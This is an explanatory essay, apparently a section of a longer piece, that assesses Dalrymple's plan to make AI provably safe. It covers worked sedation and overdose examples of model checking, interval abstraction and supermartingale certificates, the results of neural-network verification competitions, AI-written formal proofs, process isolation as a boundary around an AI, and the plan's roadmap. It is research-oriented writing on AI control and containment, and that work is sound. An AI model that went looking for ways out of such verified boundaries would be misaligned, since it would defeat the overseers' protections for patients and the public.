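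Ammann and colleagues consider their approach best suited to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. They think it is less suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, and they don't consider it promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated because, he says, advocates talk about well-understood closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the urgent dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters.

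A boundary guarantee looks more achievable if the AI can affect people in only a few ways. Suppose a hospital system can only dispense 40 licensed drugs at ordinary doses. The modellers would need to know what those drugs do to the body, which doctors have studied for decades, but could ignore most other ways an AI might affect people. They would still have to check 780 pairs of drugs for dangerous interactions, and many more combinations of three or more.

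## Whether the proofs can be found

Even with a trusted model of the hospital and an agreed requirement, someone would have to prove that the AI's policy meets the requirement in the model. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple explains that the superintelligence searching for the policy would hand over a "much smaller policy network" along with a proof. Only the small network would act, and he doesn't propose to prove anything about the superintelligence itself. Three existing methods could supply such proofs, and the example of a sedated patient can illustrate each one.

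### Model checking on a finite model

Suppose the patient is waking up after an operation and her sedation has four levels. At level 0 she is awake and the policy stops. At level 3 she stops breathing, which counts as a violation. Each minute, under the policy's dosing, she moves up a level with probability 1/4 and down a level with probability 3/4.

A probabilistic model checker works backwards from the deadline. With one minute left, a patient at level 2 has a 1/4 chance of a violation, and a patient at level 1 has none. With two minutes left, a patient at level 1 has a 1/16 chance, because the level could rise twice in a row. Each new entry is an average of entries from the row above, weighted by the probability of each move. The entry for level 3 is always 1.

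| Minutes left | Chance of a violation from level 1 | From level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.297 |
| No limit | 0.077 | 0.308 |

Knightian uncertainty adds little work here. If the chance of rising could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3, the checker uses whichever value is worst at each step.

The number of possible states makes proofs hard to find. The earlier hospital model had 250 variables for one patient and her surroundings. Even if each variable had only two values, the model would have about 2 × 10⁷⁵ states. Model checkers can treat many similar states as one, but this helps only if the system is regular enough.

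### Interval abstraction

Drug levels are continuous, so a realistic model has infinitely many states. Interval abstraction groups them into finitely many cells. For each pair of cells, it records the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in one cell to the other. A model checker can then compute the best and worst cases.

Suppose a patient starts with none of the drug in her blood. Every hour the level halves, and then a dose adds an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 mg per litre. A level above 4 is an overdose. From a level of x, the chance of an overdose in the next hour is x/8. If the range from 0 to 4 is split into two equal cells, this chance is between 0 and 0.25 in the lower cell and between 0.25 and 0.5 in the upper one. She can't overdose in the first hour, and afterwards she is equally likely to be in either cell, so her chance of an overdose within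 two hours is between 0.125 and 0.375.

| Number of cells | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |

The true risk is 0.25, so every row is correct. But if the limit were 0.3 (far too high for an overdose), a verifier with four cells would reject the policy even though it is within the limit, while one with ten cells would accept it.

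Making the cells finer increases their number much faster when there are more variables. Ten cells per variable means a million cells for six variables and 10⁵⁰ for the 50 variables inside the patient.

### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale certificate can prove a bound on risk without computing the risk of every state. It is a function that gives each state a nonnegative number, which must be large in the bad states and must not grow on average while the policy runs.

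Suppose the sedation scale now runs from 0 to 10, the patient stops breathing at 10, and she starts at level 1. She still rises with probability 1/4 and falls with probability 3/4. Try the function 2ⁿ, where n is her level. Its average value a minute later is

¼ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ + ¾ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.875 × 2ⁿ

so it shrinks by an eighth on average. It starts at 2 and would be 1,024 at level 10. If her chance of ever reaching level 10 were p, the average value would eventually be at least 1,024p. But the average never rises above 2, so p is at most 2/1,024, or 1 in 512. This bound holds however long the policy runs.

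The function 3ⁿ stays constant on average and gives a much tighter bound of 1 in 19,683, compared with a true risk of 1 in 29,524. However, 3ⁿ stops being a valid certificate if the chance of rising exceeds 1/4, while 2ⁿ remains valid up to 1/3, even if the chance changes from minute to minute. This makes 2ⁿ the better certificate if the modellers are unsure how the patient will respond.

Checking a certificate means checking one inequality per state, and each inequality covers only one step. In a continuous model, the function is often a neural network, and the verifier has to establish the inequality for infinitely many states at once. Finding a suitable function is usually harder than checking one. Powers of two are an obvious guess for a single sedation scale, but nobody could guess the right function for a whole hospital. *A list of core AI safety problems* includes a variant, the reach-avoid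 supermartingale, among the forms a proof certificate might take. This variant also shows that the policy reaches its goal, which rules out policies that are safe only because they do nothing.

### Sound bounds that may be too loose

A commenter on Dalrymple's list didn't believe the model checking could work "even in principle". Some tools build a finite model by recording a neural network's action in each state, and then check that model. The commenter argued that the world has too many states and actions for this, so researchers would either run out of time and miss some, or merge states into coarser ones and depend on the quality of the merging.

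Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He expects AI to learn most of the coarse-graining, and he accepts that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he thinks a verifier can compute sound bounds on an infinite model in finite time, and he pointed the commenter to interval abstraction. The bounds might be too loose to justify using the policy, in which case it would never leave the box, and the result would be "a flop rather than a foom". (A foom is a runaway increase in an AI's power.)

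Failing to find a proof is harmless only if people leave the system switched off. After years of failed attempts, they might be tempted to relax the requirement or to use a rival system that has no proof.

Dalrymple also conceded that existing methods probably won't scale well. He proposed using powerful AI to search for certificates that combine many kinds of argument, instead of dividing the whole world into one set of cells. This requires a way to build the world model from components, which he called "the hard part". The commenter said this made a lot of sense.

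### What neural-network verifiers can do now

In 2023, supporters of the plan pointed out that the best methods could verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Dalrymple also cited VNN-COMP, an annual competition, as evidence that people can prove statements about every possible input to a network.

A typical task in neural network verification is to prove that no small change to a picture will make a network misclassify it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track (94 percent). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The main track had 24 sets of tasks, up from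 the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report for the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The 94 percent figure partly reflects selection, because people propose tasks that they think tools might settle within minutes. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the set of tasks that uses it dates from 2022, and some of those tasks change only a single pixel. The vision transformer tasks use two deliberately small networks with about 70,000 parameters each, while today's large language models, which share the same basic design, have hundreds of billions.

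Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate, and tools still can't find some proofs. Researchers trained one image classifier in the competition with a method designed for provable robustness. It classified 83.5 percent of test pictures correctly, but they could prove the correct answer stable under small changes to the picture for only 66 percent. On 60,000 tasks across six such networks, the winning tool left 5 percent unsettled after trying each for 1,000 seconds.

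In the tasks closest to the hospital's chatbot, small networks sort sentences, including requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network takes as input. The proof covers only the small network, so it can't show that the language model has represented the patient's question correctly.

The competition also includes certificates for controllers. One set covers control problems with two to six state variables, where the verifier must show that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it. Another concerns the stability of a simulated drone and uses a function that must fall at every step. These certificates resemble supermartingales but involve no chance, so they don't bound a probability. Researchers have an algorithm that learns reach-avoid supermartingales, but they designed it for similarly small problems, such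 as balancing a pendulum and avoiding collisions. A model of a hospital would need far more variables than these problems have.

Dalrymple's design needs proofs that another program can check, and even the successful tools don't yet produce them. A tool doesn't have to supply such a proof when it reports that a property holds, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without these proofs, users have to trust the tool, and the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place.

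### Proofs written by AI

Proof search has changed far more since 2023 than network size has. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

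The comparison makes Claude's result look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show mainly that certain test programs won't crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of one type of processor, RISC-V. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) announced a proof covering the entire run of a program on x86, a more common processor type that is harder to model.

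These results weaken the argument that the state space is too large for proofs. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs under 64 megabytes, and each proof covers all of them. It can do so because a program handles most inputs in the same few ways, so one argument about a loop can cover every number of times the loop runs. Whether a proof is feasible depends more on this regularity than on the number of states. Nobody designed hospitals or the weights of a neural network to be regular in the way that programmers design software.

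AI has also proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described how Claude took 11 days to write a complete, 13-million-line proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Lean has checked this proof but that almost no human had yet understood any of the 372 results. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines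 of Lean.

Dalrymple's design relies on an untrusted prover to find proofs and a simple checker to verify them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) recommends the same division of labour for ordinary software.

In 2023, however, Dalrymple expected certificates to be "probably mostly not" in Lean's style. He wanted a new proof language that was fast to check and let neural networks serve as steps in an argument. People can write supermartingale arguments in Lean, but it is unclear whether Lean could check one for a large neural network in a reasonable time.

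No search can find a valid proof of a false statement. If the patient's worst-case risk in the model is 2 percent, even a superintelligence can't prove that it is below 1 percent. Someone has to change the policy, the model or the requirement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*, from experience at a verification company, that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. This fits Dalrymple's view that specification and modelling are the hard part.

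### A boundary that software can already prove

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory. Isolation between processes is a kind of boundary, and engineers can define it exactly by comparing two runs of the computer. Process B starts with the same memory and receives the same permitted messages in both runs, but process A behaves differently. B is isolated from A if B's memory is identical in both runs at every step. In Critch's terms, B's memory is the viscera, the permitted messages are the passive boundary, and infiltration from A must be zero.

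Engineers can prove that A cannot interfere with B by checking one operation at a time. If no single operation allows interference, no sequence of operations will, including attacks nobody has thought of. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US military research programme, as a demonstration that an "unhackable" isolation environment is possible with enough engineering effort. Such an environment would put a provable boundary around the AI, but not around the patient. He wants developers to build one before they train any model large enough to cause a serious accident.

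The form of the definition and the step-by-step argument both carry over to people. But the computer keeps a table of which memory belongs to which process, and no such table exists for a patient and her pacemaker. Engineers can also aim for zero leakage between processes, whereas a requirement about people needs a threshold for acceptable leakage.

The biggest difference is that the processor enforces the boundary. It blocks any forbidden access, so the proof needn't consider what process A is trying to do or what happens elsewhere in the world. A patient's body has no comparable protection against a needle, so a proof about her has to trace the effects of the AI's actions through nurses, pumps and pharmacies until they reach her or stop. The hospital could add some enforcement. If the AI's only route to her blood is through a drug cabinet that never releases more than a fixed dose, a proof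 about the cabinet covers much of that route.

Isolation doesn't protect a process from permitted messages either. If B has a bug, A can send an ordinary-looking message that makes B destroy its own files, and the isolation proof remains valid. Similarly, the chatbot could harm the patient through their permitted conversation without violating isolation.

### The robot factory

The sceptic's robot factory challenge was to have a superintelligence design an extremely efficient factory for making robots, and to prove the factory safe. The sceptic considered this a minimum, since AI systems that couldn't run such a factory safely wouldn't be of much use. The sceptic also asked how the plan would handle household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and designs for physical products.

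A proof may be feasible for part of the factory if engineers divide it up. Suppose it has 1,000 robot arms with six joints each. If each joint's range of motion is divided into ten cells, the arms together have 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of positions. But if each arm has its own cage, engineers can prove separately that it stays inside, whatever the other arms do. They then have to check only a million combinations per arm, or a billion altogether. If each arm has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out in a year, the chance that any of them does is at most one in a thousand. This works only because the cages separate the arms, so clear boundaries between the parts of a system can make proofs about it much easier.

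The robots that leave the factory are a bigger problem, because one might work for twenty years in homes that nobody has modelled. The verifier could prove only that every robot leaves with an approved controller, but then somebody has to show that the controller is safe in a home with children and stairs. Cages also take up floor space, and the most efficient factory might not divide into simple parts. Existing methods could plausibly support a proof about the factory floor, but not about everything its products will do.

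### The missing prototype

The same sceptic thought Dalrymple's supporters should test the plan with minimal prototypes, expecting these to fail and thinking it better to find that out early. The supporter who had hoped for a simple video game reviewed the plan two years after helping to explain it, and similarly argued that someone should have built the game by then unless the plan was less straightforward than it looked.

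In one small attempt in 2023, Dalrymple, Critch and two others spent a few days training a program to divide a continuous state space into cells, with promising early results in low dimensions. A non-profit planned another, a simplified version of the whole architecture for decisions such as how to divide a public budget. The reviewer thought the non-profit had tried something but knew of no public result.

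Claude's software proofs now demonstrate one part of the plan well, the search for proofs by an untrusted AI. No public prototype seems to combine this with a world model that contains people, Knightian uncertainty about what they do, and a boundary requirement. Such a prototype could be small. It could give a simulated patient a position and a single bit of inner state, as in the earlier example, and let a policy affect her through both permitted and forbidden routes. That would fit within the six variables that verifiers already handle. It would show whether the definitions work together, though not that the method scales.

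### The roadmap

In 2023 the plan also came with a roadmap, based on everything going as fast as possible.

| Stage | Target date |
|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 |
| First projects in industry | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Joint commitment by AI laboratories | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 |
| International consortium to build the system | 2029 |

The reviewer noticed that Dalrymple skipped the small early projects when he went to ARIA. The joint commitment was supposed to be the critical step, but Dalrymple no longer believes all the major developers will agree to one. The 2029 date was meant to keep the plan from feeling like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly.

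Those dates may now be too late. AI models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by November 2026, more than a year before the last date for the laboratories' commitment. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers before 2028, both the commitment and the consortium could come after the systems they were meant to govern.

Faster AI progress makes proofs easier to find. It would also help with the world model, which the plan always expected near-human AI to help write. But an AI that can turn millions of scientific papers into a formal model can probably also do AI research. The laboratories would have to agree to use it for the model just when they were most tempted to use it to build a stronger AI.
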